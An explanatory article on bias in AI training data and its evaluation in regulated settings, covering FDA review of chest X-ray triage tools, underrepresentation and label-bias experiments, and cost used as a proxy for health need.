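# Bias in training data and the evaluation of AI tools in regulated settings

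## What does a regulator look at when it judges an AI tool?

Bias in training data is a systematic flaw in the examples an AI tool learns from. The examples may leave out some kinds of people, or contain wrong answers more often for one group than for another. Hospitals, employers, banks, insurers and courts use tools trained on past records to help make decisions such as whose scan a doctor reads first, who gets an interview and who gets a loan. In many of these fields the law requires somebody to check the tool, usually by running it on past records and comparing its outputs with what happened. A flaw in the records can therefore affect both the tool and its test results.

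### A tool that reads chest X-rays

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall. A large one can be an emergency, so hospitals want a radiologist to see it quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared several AI tools that help with this. The FDA (2026) cleared one of them, CXRDetectAI from the Texas company NeurocareAI, on July 8. The software marks each chest X-ray "critical" or "routine" in the radiologist's worklist. It does not diagnose, and a radiologist still reads every image.

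A developer builds such a tool from training data, the examples from which the model learns. The maker of Annalise Enterprise, a rival product that the FDA (2025) cleared the year before, trained a neural network on more than 750,000 chest X-ray studies. Radiologists had given each study a label, the recorded answer. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, and it turns the pixels of an image into a score, here between 0 and 1. The training program compares the score with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the mismatch, and repeats this across the whole collection many times. Using any pattern in the pixels that goes along with the label will shrink the mismatch, whether or not a doctor would recognise the pattern as a sign of disease. The developer then picks a threshold, the score above which the tool raises a flag.

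With that many adjustable numbers, a model can come close to memorising its examples, so good results on them mean little. Developers therefore measure the tool on a test set, which is a group of examples not used in training. The simplest way to get one is to shuffle a single database and set a fifth of it aside. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, the FDA statisticians Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023) warned against this because the test data then resemble the training data "too well", and performance looks better than it will be in practice. They recommended external validation, which means testing on data from places or times that played no part in building the tool. NeurocareAI tested on 839 X-rays from a data supplier, Segmed, and described them as entirely independent of its training data. Annalise used 3,252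 consecutive cases from four US hospital networks.

Somebody also has to decide which of those 839 images really show a pneumothorax. That decision is the reference standard, the best available account of the truth, against which the tool's outputs are scored. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for device makers issued that January, defines the term similarly. For CXRDetectAI, three board-certified radiologists set the standard. For Annalise, two radiologists judged each case and a third settled disagreements. A panel's opinion is good evidence about a patient's lung, but it can still be wrong, so the FDA asks makers to describe the uncertainty in their reference standard and, where clinicians set it, how much those clinicians differed.

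### Scoring the tool

NeurocareAI reported its pneumothorax results as percentages. Only one set of whole numbers fits them:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 21 | 206 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 628 | 633 |
| Total | 190 | 649 | 839 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool finds, here 185 of 190, or 97.4%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the tool wrongly flags, here 21 of 649, or 3.2%. Medical documents usually give specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false positive rate, or 96.8%.

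The selection rate is the share of all people whom the tool flags, here 206 of 839, or 24.6%. For an X-ray tool, this number matters mostly to the people who schedule radiologists. In hiring, where "flagged" means "invited to interview", auditors often start with it. Unlike the other measures, it can be computed without a reference standard.

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting half. For a random pair from the 190 cases and 649 non-cases, the chance that the tool flagged only the case is 0.974 × 0.968, or about 0.942. The chance of a tie, with both flagged or neither, is about 0.057, and half of that is 0.028. The sum is 0.971 when calculated from unrounded figures. NeurocareAI reported 0.979 because the scores behind the flags break many of the ties.

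The same model performs differently depending on the threshold chosen for it. At a threshold of 0.20, Annalise's tool found 97.1% of pneumothoraces with a false positive rate of 11.8%. At 0.40, it found 90.7% with a false positive rate of 3.3%. AUC accounts for this by summarizing performance over all possible thresholds. That makes it useful for comparing models, but it can't be used to judge whether the threshold in use is sensible.

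Calibration is the match between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. Of the 206 flagged images, 185 (90%) showed a pneumothorax, as did five of the 633 others (0.8%). If the software had assigned a 90% risk to the flagged images and a 1% risk to the others, it would have been well calibrated on this test set. It would be poorly calibrated in an ordinary hospital, because almost 23% of the test images show a pneumothorax, far more than a typical day's chest X-rays would. If the true share were 2% and the tool kept the same sensitivity and false positive rate, only 38% of flagged patients would have the condition, far below the predicted 90%. AUC would not reveal this problem, since it depends only on the order of the scores. Chen and colleagues described the same problem in models trained on an even split of sick and healthy patients, and recommended rescaling the predicted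 risks to the population in which the tool will be used.

Sensitivity also depends on the test set. Of the 190 pneumothoraces, 167 were large and 23 were small. The tool found 164 of the large ones and 21 of the small ones. If half the cases had been small, sensitivity would have been closer to 95%. Each of these figures therefore depends on both the tool and the people it was tested on.

### Four kinds of check

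CXRDetectAI reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. NeurocareAI compared it with an older X-ray tool that had a sensitivity of 88.9% for pneumothorax. The company also set pass marks in advance, including an AUC above 0.95 and 95% confidence intervals entirely above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. It broke the results down by age, sex, race, scanner manufacturer and region. Novel or riskier devices take other routes, and the riskiest class needs clinical evidence before approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA's detailed advice on AI evidence is not binding and was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reported that month in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had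 made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027.

Under the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems must undergo a "conformity assessment", which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body, according to the original text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 43*. (The EU has since amended that article.) The provider verifies its quality management system and examines its technical documentation, following the procedure set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. Products already covered by certain EU safety laws follow the assessment procedures in those laws, which can involve an independent "notified body".

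Hiring audits are much narrower. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, the best-known example, requires an independent auditor to compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using impact ratios (each group's rate divided by that of the most selected group). The auditor does not have to find out whether the tool picked people who would do the job well, and nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done it.

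To validate a credit model, a bank team separate from the one that built it checks whether the model ranks borrowers correctly, whether predicted default rates match actual ones, and whether both still hold for loans made after the development period. Bank supervisors can then review the team's work. Lenders generally test for discrimination separately, often with different staff.

In all four settings, the evidence comes mostly from the company that built the tool or the one that uses it. The FDA usually reads a manufacturer's study rather than running the software on its own X-rays. Annalise tested its software on cases it had already assembled for three earlier FDA submissions. This isn't improper, and good medical test data are expensive, but whoever supplies the data also makes many small decisions about what to include. Chen and colleagues described two skin-disease apps that share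 a diagnostic model. One has a stricter filter for blurry photographs and rejects more of the hard cases, so it appears more accurate. They suggested calculating the worst case by counting every rejected image as a failure. If a filter had discarded ten further pneumothoraces before the X-ray test, the reported sensitivity would still be 97.4%, but the worst-case figure would be 185 of 200, or 92.5%.

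### What "bias" means

People in these fields use one word for different complaints, and a tool can deserve one of them without the others.

Statisticians use "bias" to mean error in a consistent direction that collecting more data does not remove. A credit model that overestimates everyone's risk of default by five percentage points is biased in this sense, even though the error is the same for every group. The FDA uses the related term "AI bias" to mean a tendency to produce systematically incorrect results because of limits in the training data or wrong assumptions in the learning process.

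Unequal performance is a difference between groups in one of the measures above. CXRDetectAI had a sensitivity of 99.2% for men and 94.4% for women, which means it missed one man and four women. With only five missed images, the difference could well be due to chance. The FDA wants results broken down by group because a good overall figure can hide a poor one for a subgroup, and a device that works badly for some patients may be unsafe for them.

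No metric can settle whether an AI tool discriminates unlawfully, because that is a legal conclusion. It depends on the jurisdiction, the traits the law protects, the kind of decision, and often whether the decision-maker had a good enough reason. US civil rights law has traditionally distinguished between treating people differently because of a protected trait and applying a neutral-looking rule that falls harder on one group without adequate justification. A hiring tool could predict job performance equally well for men and women and still select them at different rates. A court would need to know much more than those rates to decide whether this was lawful. Discrimination can also be unlawful without any statistical error, as when a lender knowingly turns away good applicants of one religion.

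### What a random split leaves in place

A held-out test set is a good remedy for memorisation because the model was not trained on its examples. It does much less to address flaws in the collection those examples came from.

The FDA's draft guidance mentions image collections in which every diseased patient was scanned on the same machine, or in which a ruler appears in the photographs of melanomas. Even a weaker association can make a model look accurate when it has not learned to detect the disease. For example, a hospital might use a portable X-ray machine for its sickest patients and have an archive of 10,000 studies, 1,000 of which show a pneumothorax. If the portable machine took 900 of those 1,000 images and 900 of the 9,000 without a pneumothorax, a model that had learned only to recognise the portable machine would have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%.

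A random held-out set of 2,000 studies will contain roughly 200 pneumothoraces, about 180 of them from the portable machine, and roughly 1,800 other images, also with about 180 from the portable machine. The model will flag about 90% of the pneumothoraces and 10% of the other images, just as before. A larger test set would only narrow the confidence intervals around those figures. The model would flag every patient at a hospital that uses only portable machines and none at a hospital that never uses them.

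A random split also carries faulty labels into the test set. If the hospital's radiologists missed one pneumothorax in ten, the test labels will miss them at about the same rate, and a tool that repeats those errors will be scored as correct. People missing from the archive will be missing from the test set too. Because random splitting gives the training and test data the same distribution as the source, the test gives a fair estimate of how the tool performs on more data from that source, but a regulator needs to know how it will perform on the people it will be used on.

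In its draft guidance, the FDA warns that when development and validation data share the same confounders, it may be particularly hard to identify the spurious correlations behind seemingly correct predictions. A confounder here is a feature that accompanies the disease in the data without being part of it, such as the use of a portable machine for the sickest patients. The agency's main advice is to take test data from different sites than those used in development, and it suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. This should help when the new sites have different practices. If all three also use the portable machine for their sickest patients, the test results will look good at every site despite the confounder.

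## How does bias in training data reach a tool's outputs?

Training reduces the average mismatch between the model's outputs and the labels across everyone in the training data, treating every label as correct. It does not require the model to work equally well for each group.

### What minimising an average does

A group is underrepresented when its share of the data is smaller than its share of the people the tool will be used on. Suppose a collection has 950 X-rays of men and 50 of women, and training can produce one of two rules. Rule A misclassifies 10% of the men's X-rays and 30% of the women's, a total of 110 errors. Rule B misclassifies 12% of the men's and 10% of the women's, a total of 119. Training favours rule A because it makes fewer errors overall, although its error rate is three times as high for women as for men. With 500 X-rays of each sex, rule A would make 200 errors and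 rule B 110, so training would favour rule B.

The harm here arises because no single rule works well for both men and women. If one rule got only 10% of each sex wrong, training would favour it whatever the proportion of women in the data, and adding more women would help little. A large neural network can use different rules for men and women, but it needs enough examples of women to fit theirs.

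More data of the same kind does not correct label bias (errors in labels that fall more heavily on one group). Suppose a hospital recorded every pneumothorax in men but only 80% of those in women. If 60% of ambiguous X-rays in each group show a pneumothorax, 60% of the men's will be labelled positive but only 48% of the women's, so the best-fitting scores are 0.60 and 0.48. At a threshold of 0.5, the tool flags the men and not the women. In general, if a fraction *f* of women's true cases lack the right label, the best-fitting score for a woman is (1 − *f*) times the true probability. Once *f* passes one half, even an unmistakable pneumothorax in a woman scores below 0.5.

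Differences between groups can affect a tool's outputs even when every label is right. Adult is a dataset of 1994 US census records that researchers use to practise predicting who earns more than $50,000. In it, 44.5% of married people earn more than that, compared with 6.7% of everyone else. If a married and an unmarried person both have an education and job that are three times as common among high earners as among low earners, Bayes' rule gives the married person a 71% chance of a high income and the unmarried person 18%. A tool that predicts a high income when the chance is above 50% would pick only the married person. This threshold minimises average error, but the tool misses a larger share of the unmarried high earners.

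### Why deleting the group variable fails

All of these calculations assume that the model can infer which group each person belongs to. Deleting the column that records the group often doesn't prevent this, because other inputs reveal it. These proxy features include first names on a CV, postcodes and browsing histories, and several weak ones can together predict the group well. With images, there may be no column to delete. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, trained models to predict a patient's sex from medical images and reached an AUC of at least 0.98 with chest X-rays, but only 0.64 with photographs of the retina.

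They also showed why this number matters for label bias. For any image, the chance of a positive label is

P(label | image) = Σ P(label | image, group) × P(group | image),

where the sum runs over the groups. The score is therefore a blend of what each group's labels support, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to each group. Suppose the hospital missed 60% of pneumothoraces in women and none in men. If the image reveals the patient's sex, a clear case scores 0.40 in a woman and 1.00 in a man. If it reveals nothing and half the patients are women, both score 0.70, and the tool flags both. The correct labels of the men have rescued the women. If 90% of the patients are women, both score 0.46 and the tool misses everybody.

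To test this, Jones and colleagues mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases in eleven pairings of a medical dataset with a patient characteristic, then tested the trained models against the original labels. Where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, they found no significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled group but mostly not for the other. Disease models trained on the altered labels also encoded more information about group membership where the images contained more of it, a pattern that did not appear in models trained on the original labels. Information about a patient's sex helps a model fit labels that depend on sex, so label bias itself makes the model more likely to use that information.

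The groups need not be demographic. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used mammograms from three scanner manufacturers, whose images a model could tell apart perfectly. They relabelled dense breasts as not dense in 30% of the patients in the dense category nearest the borderline. When they did this only to images from Fujifilm machines, which made up 2.7% of the collection, sensitivity on those images fell from 92% to 75% but barely changed for the other manufacturers.

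Label bias can also affect a tool's outputs through the threshold. Stanley and colleagues set the threshold so that the model flagged 10% of the negatives in a validation set, which is data that developers hold back to tune a model. If some of those negatives are mislabelled positives, they get high scores, and the developer has to raise the threshold to keep the rate at 10%. Hologic images made up 89% of the collection. When their training labels contained errors, the model's sensitivity on Hologic images was 90% with correct validation labels and 52% with validation labels that had the same errors.

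### Damaging the data on purpose

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the mechanisms using five sets of tabular records and two image collections, which gave eight pairings of a dataset with a group. They split each dataset at random, then introduced bias into the training and validation data but not the test set. To create underrepresentation, they deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's examples. To create label bias, they flipped 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results. The models never received the group variable as an input.

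A positive label here is the outcome that favours the person, such as a good credit rating or a finding that leads to treatment. The table gives the sensitivity gap, which is the advantaged group's sensitivity minus the disadvantaged group's. The last column shows how well a separate model could predict a person's group from the remaining inputs.

| Dataset and positive label | Groups (disadvantaged last) | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | AUC for predicting group |
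|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, high income | men, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, high income | married, unmarried | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas, no reoffence | white, Black | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, low violent crime in a community | white, other | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables, employed | white, other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
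| German, good credit | over 25, 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, disease present | men, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin photographs, tumour present | light skin, dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

The figures for tabular data come from logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs. Ceccon and colleagues also tried two other kinds of model and found broadly similar results.

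Removing a group entirely usually changed little. In the X-ray data, sensitivity fell from 44% to 39% for women and from 46% to 45% for men. The clear exception was women in the Adult dataset, where the gap grew from 0.08 to 0.21. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, it grew from 0.10 to 0.30, more than it did when 20% of the labels were flipped. Deleting only 80% of the women left that gap at 0.12, so keeping a fifth of them was nearly as good as keeping them all.

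Removing unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap for them, probably because of the base rate. A model trained only on married people has no examples showing that high incomes are rare among unmarried people, so it applies the patterns from married people and identifies more of the unmarried high earners.

Flipping labels did far more damage. The X-ray gap rose from 0.01 to 0.09 with 20% of women's positive labels flipped, to 0.40 with 80% and to 0.48 with all of them. With all of them flipped, the model found 3% of the disease in women and 52% in men. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell only from 0.64 to 0.59, so somebody watching the overall figure could have taken this for a modest decline. Flipping 20% of the labels was about as bad for women as leaving them out of training, with sensitivities of 40% and 39% respectively. The gap was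 wider with flipped labels mainly because men's sensitivity was higher.

### Strong proxies, and people with faulty labels

When every positive label was flipped, the four pairings with an AUC above 0.9 in the last column had gaps between 0.48 and 0.67, and the two below 0.7 had gaps of 0.15 and 0.09. These datasets differ in many other ways, so a further experiment on Adult (men and women) and Folktables gives better evidence. Ceccon and colleagues removed the input most closely correlated with the group, retrained, and repeated this until a model could guess the group no better than chance. Each flipped label widened the gap less as more proxies were removed.

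A model can perform terribly even when the gap between groups is small. In Compas, a set of records on criminal defendants, flipping every positive label for Black defendants cut the model's sensitivity for them from 68% to 7%. Because the data contained only weak proxies for race, sensitivity for white defendants also fell, from 85% to 22%, and the gap between the two groups shrank. One type of model predicted that everyone would reoffend, which gave it a gap of zero.

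Deleting a strong proxy can therefore help when the labels are biased. Ceccon and colleagues found that dropping the strongest proxy sharply reduced unfairness between married and unmarried people in the Adult dataset but did almost nothing in Folktables. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) offers a more precise test for which inputs to drop. A developer should exclude a feature if, with the other inputs held fixed, its association with the recorded label runs in the opposite direction to its association with the true outcome. For example, if two people have identical arrest records, the one from a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer offences to get that record. A model trained to predict arrest would give that person a higher risk score because of the neighbourhood.

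Recruiting more people from a neglected group can also backfire if their labels are poor. When 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were flipped to negative, sensitivity for that group was lower in seven of the eight pairings than when the group was left out of training. Sensitivity fell from 37% to 22% for unmarried people and from 72% to 55% for Black defendants. Two of the other five drops were one percentage point, as was the rise in the one exception, women's X-rays. The published summary of this comparison reports that including women still narrowed the gap for X-rays by 0.03, but the separate results in the table imply that the gap widened by 0.03.

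Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field puts too much emphasis on underrepresentation in training data, but they warn against using their results as a reason to neglect inclusion. They would use scarce, well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing first, because nobody can measure performance for a group that is missing from the test set.

### Where underrepresentation did matter

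Research on face analysis helped make underrepresentation the standard explanation for unequal performance. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Two widely used face collections were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned, which made imbalance a plausible cause. But the researchers tested finished products without varying the training data, so they could not determine what caused the gap.

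Later work did vary the data. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) found that training on a balanced face collection gave more consistent sensitivity across racial groups, at slightly lower overall accuracy. In *SynthFaces* (2026), a face recognition model trained on balanced synthetic faces had an average error ratio between racial groups of 1.10, where 1.0 is parity, against 1.53 for a model trained on another synthetic collection. The balanced model was also less accurate overall. The collections differ in more than balance, so balance may not explain all of the difference. Changing the racial makeup of the training data also does not always reduce bias. In *Gone With the Bits* (2025), training image-compression models only on African faces reduced the racial bias in one model and hardly changed it in the others.

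The X-ray evidence is more direct. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models on men only, women only and mixtures of the two, keeping the size of the training set and the number of cases of each disease constant. Over 20 random splits, AUC was consistently lower for the sex missing from the training data. When one sex made up a quarter of the training data, the models still performed significantly worse on that sex than models trained on an even mix. However, models trained on only one sex were not significantly better for that sex than models trained on an even mix.

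Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the exercise with one image per patient, because some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184. The sex ratio in the training data still affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but it did not explain the gaps between men and women. For pneumothorax in the NIH images, models did better on men even after training only on women. In CheXpert, another large collection, the pattern was reversed. When they trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the models were trained on. This suggests that the gaps came from something in the NIH test images or their labels.

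Dermatology has a similar history. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021) reported that existing algorithms did worse on a new, more diverse set of photographs, partly because it included dark skin and uncommon diseases. Researchers later narrowed the skin-tone gap by fine-tuning (further training) the algorithms on diverse images, and *DDI-CoCo* (2024) replicated this result. Fine-tuning on new photographs can change the mix of diseases as well as the mix of skin tones, and *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) examines which matters more. The evidence on sex is clearer because *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) varied the ratio of men to women directly. It found that heavily skewed training data favoured the majority sex.

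### What could reconcile the findings

Some of the disagreement is about emphasis. Larrazabal et al. and Ceccon et al. both used the NIH X-rays, and both found that leaving women out of the training data made the model significantly worse for women relative to men. Larrazabal et al. replaced the women with men and measured AUC. Ceccon et al. removed women without replacing them and measured sensitivity at a threshold, and the effect looked small compared with that of bad labels.

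In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) give the best general explanation so far. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and computes the score from that list. The researchers hypothesized that a group's share of the training data matters only to the extent that the network represents the group's cases differently from other people's. They measured this difference by total variation distance, which is 0 when two groups with the same label have identical representations and 1 when their representations don't overlap. They proved that if this distance is at most ε, two models that share the same representation but learned from different mixes of groups will differ in accuracy on any group by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy.

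In a toy example, a network was trained to sort handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into odd and even. Changing the share of green digits in later training made almost no difference, because a green 7 has the same shape as a red one. Cutting the share of digits above 5 greatly reduced accuracy on those digits, because examples of 1 and 3 do little to show that 7 is odd.

In tests on real data, a chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A model for skin images was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none of them. With two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing by the X-ray's view or procedure raised accuracy within groups by about three percentage points. The effects were modest, partly because the models' earlier training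 data had included all the groups. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as large.

A disease model doesn't necessarily rely on a patient's sex, even though sex is easy to predict from a chest X-ray. If the labels are sound and pneumothorax looks much the same in both sexes, a model gains little by treating men and women differently, and a shortage of women in the training data does little harm. But sex becomes useful for fitting the labels when the women's cases are mislabeled. That would explain why missing women had a weak effect and faulty labels had a strong one in the same X-rays, although nobody has yet tested this whole explanation in one experiment.

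The number of labelled examples of disease may also matter. *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets* (2026) varied the age mix and the number of these positive examples together in two imaging tasks. The effect of the age mix depended on the number of positives, and its direction differed between models and tasks, so there is no single best age mix.

### The meaning of "unbiased"

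Ceccon and colleagues call their test sets unbiased, but a footnote explains that they mean simple random samples of the original dataset, without the damage they added. The test sets therefore keep the original's flaws. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports, and Weng and colleagues found signs that many images labelled "no finding" do show disease. The starting gap of 0.01 between men and women therefore measures agreement with the NIH labels, and the gap in finding actual disease could be larger. Fitzpatrick17k has flaws too. When two dermatologists checked 504 of its photographs, they judged 3.4% mislabelled and only 69% clearly diagnostic of the recorded condition, according to *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024).

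The experiments are good at measuring the effect of adding a known bias to data that already contains an unknown amount. They add it by deleting people and flipping labels at random within a group, but real omissions are rarely random. The patients missing from a hospital archive may be those who could not get to the hospital, and their disease may be more advanced or look different on an X-ray. Deleting a random half of the women who did get there is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of leaving those patients out.

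## What if the data record the wrong thing?

The labels in a dataset can all be accurate and still record the wrong thing. An insurer knows exactly what it paid for a patient's care, but the people running a health programme may want to know how ill the patient is. If developers use payments to represent illness, the payments are a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Developers use proxy labels because the real outcome is often expensive or impossible to record. A model can predict its proxy very well, but a test set containing the same proxy doesn't show how well the model predicts the real outcome.

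### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that offer patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the inputs, scores and later outcomes for one of the largest of these tools. Researchers can rarely get such data for a commercial product.

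The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether they would benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed data on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured.

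Cost was a reasonable label because the programme aims partly to save money and sicker patients cost more on average. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic, jobs that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A simple comparison of average costs would have hidden this gap, because Black patients cost 12% more than white patients overall ($8,442 against $7,540). But they also had 58% more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20).

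### A tool that passes on cost and fails on illness

If *R* is the risk score and *Y* is an outcome, the score means the same thing for both groups when

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white].

This condition means that Black and white patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome. The tool came close to meeting it when *Y* was cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

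It failed when *Y* was illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher cholesterol and more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Other common checks would have missed the problem too. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, on how accurately they predicted cost. An auditor who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the tool was unfair to white patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the tool selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients, which gives an impact ratio of 0.63 for white patients.

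Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the tool was passing over. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) attribute this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation did not retrain the tool. A better label would probably raise the Black share by less, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real tool would have to predict, and never brought in sick white patients from below the cut-off.

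### What retraining achieved

The researchers also trained three new models on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. None used race. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
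|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%, still well below 46.5%. The three models performed fairly similarly on most outcomes, so a developer could have defended any of them. But each model did best on the label it was trained to predict. The total-cost model was the most accurate of the three on total cost and the least accurate on illness, so a regulator's ranking of the models would depend on which outcome it chose to test.

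Doctors' review did not make up for the bias in the label. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, random enrolment would have given 18.3%, and enrolling those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but by their test (P = 0.83) chance could easily explain the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%.

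The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index combining health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement was likely because the new label included health and the comparison also measured health, but the size of the drop suggests that the original label had caused most of the problem.

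### When more information makes a tool worse

Developers often give a model every input they have, on the theory that it will ignore the useless ones. With a biased label this can backfire, as when a tool that predicts arrests uses a person's neighbourhood as an input. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derived an exact expression for the damage. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the proxy, *X* the inputs a model already has and *Z* an extra input. Write *S* for the best prediction of the proxy from *X* alone, and *F* for the best prediction from *X* and *Z* together. Then

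E[(*F* − *Y*)²] − E[(*S* − *Y*)²] = *G* − 2 E[Cov(*F*, *Y* | *X*)].

The left side is the increase in squared error on the true outcome when the developer adds *Z*. *G* is the amount by which *Z* reduces squared error on the proxy, so it is positive whenever *Z* helps predict the proxy. The covariance measures how closely the predictions of the model with *Z* follow the true outcome among people with the same *X*. If the proxy is the true outcome, the covariance equals *G* and adding *Z* reduces error by *G*. If the covariance is less than half of *G*, adding *Z* makes predictions of the true outcome worse.

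Suppose a group of patients have the same current illnesses, and half of them had high medical bills last year. Without last year's bills, a model predicts that each patient will cost $10,000. When the bills are added, it predicts $12,000 for the high spenders and $8,000 for the low spenders, and both predictions of cost are correct on average. Now suppose that with equal access to care, the high spenders would have needed $10,500 worth of care and the low spenders $9,500. The simpler model misses each half's average need by $500, and the fuller model misses it by $1,500. The high spenders do need more care, but the fuller model exaggerates the difference fourfold, and any exaggeration above twofold makes it less accurate about need than the simpler model. When a proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the inputs, this exaggeration doesn't occur, and the usual advice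 to add more inputs holds.

Squared error doesn't quite measure what matters to a programme with limited places, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on the synthetic care-management data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the original to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and the other with 128, all describing current health, without past costs or demographics. Of the patients each model would enrol, they counted those who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

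A model with more inputs would normally do better when tested on how well it predicts cost. A developer who compares versions on this proxy will therefore tend to keep the inputs that do the damage, and can't detect the damage without some information about the true outcome.

### When the instrument is wrong

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates blood oxygen from how light passes through the skin. Skin pigment affects that light, and readings for patients with darker skin tend to be too high, so a patient with dangerously low oxygen can look safe. Researchers first reported problems with darker skin nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

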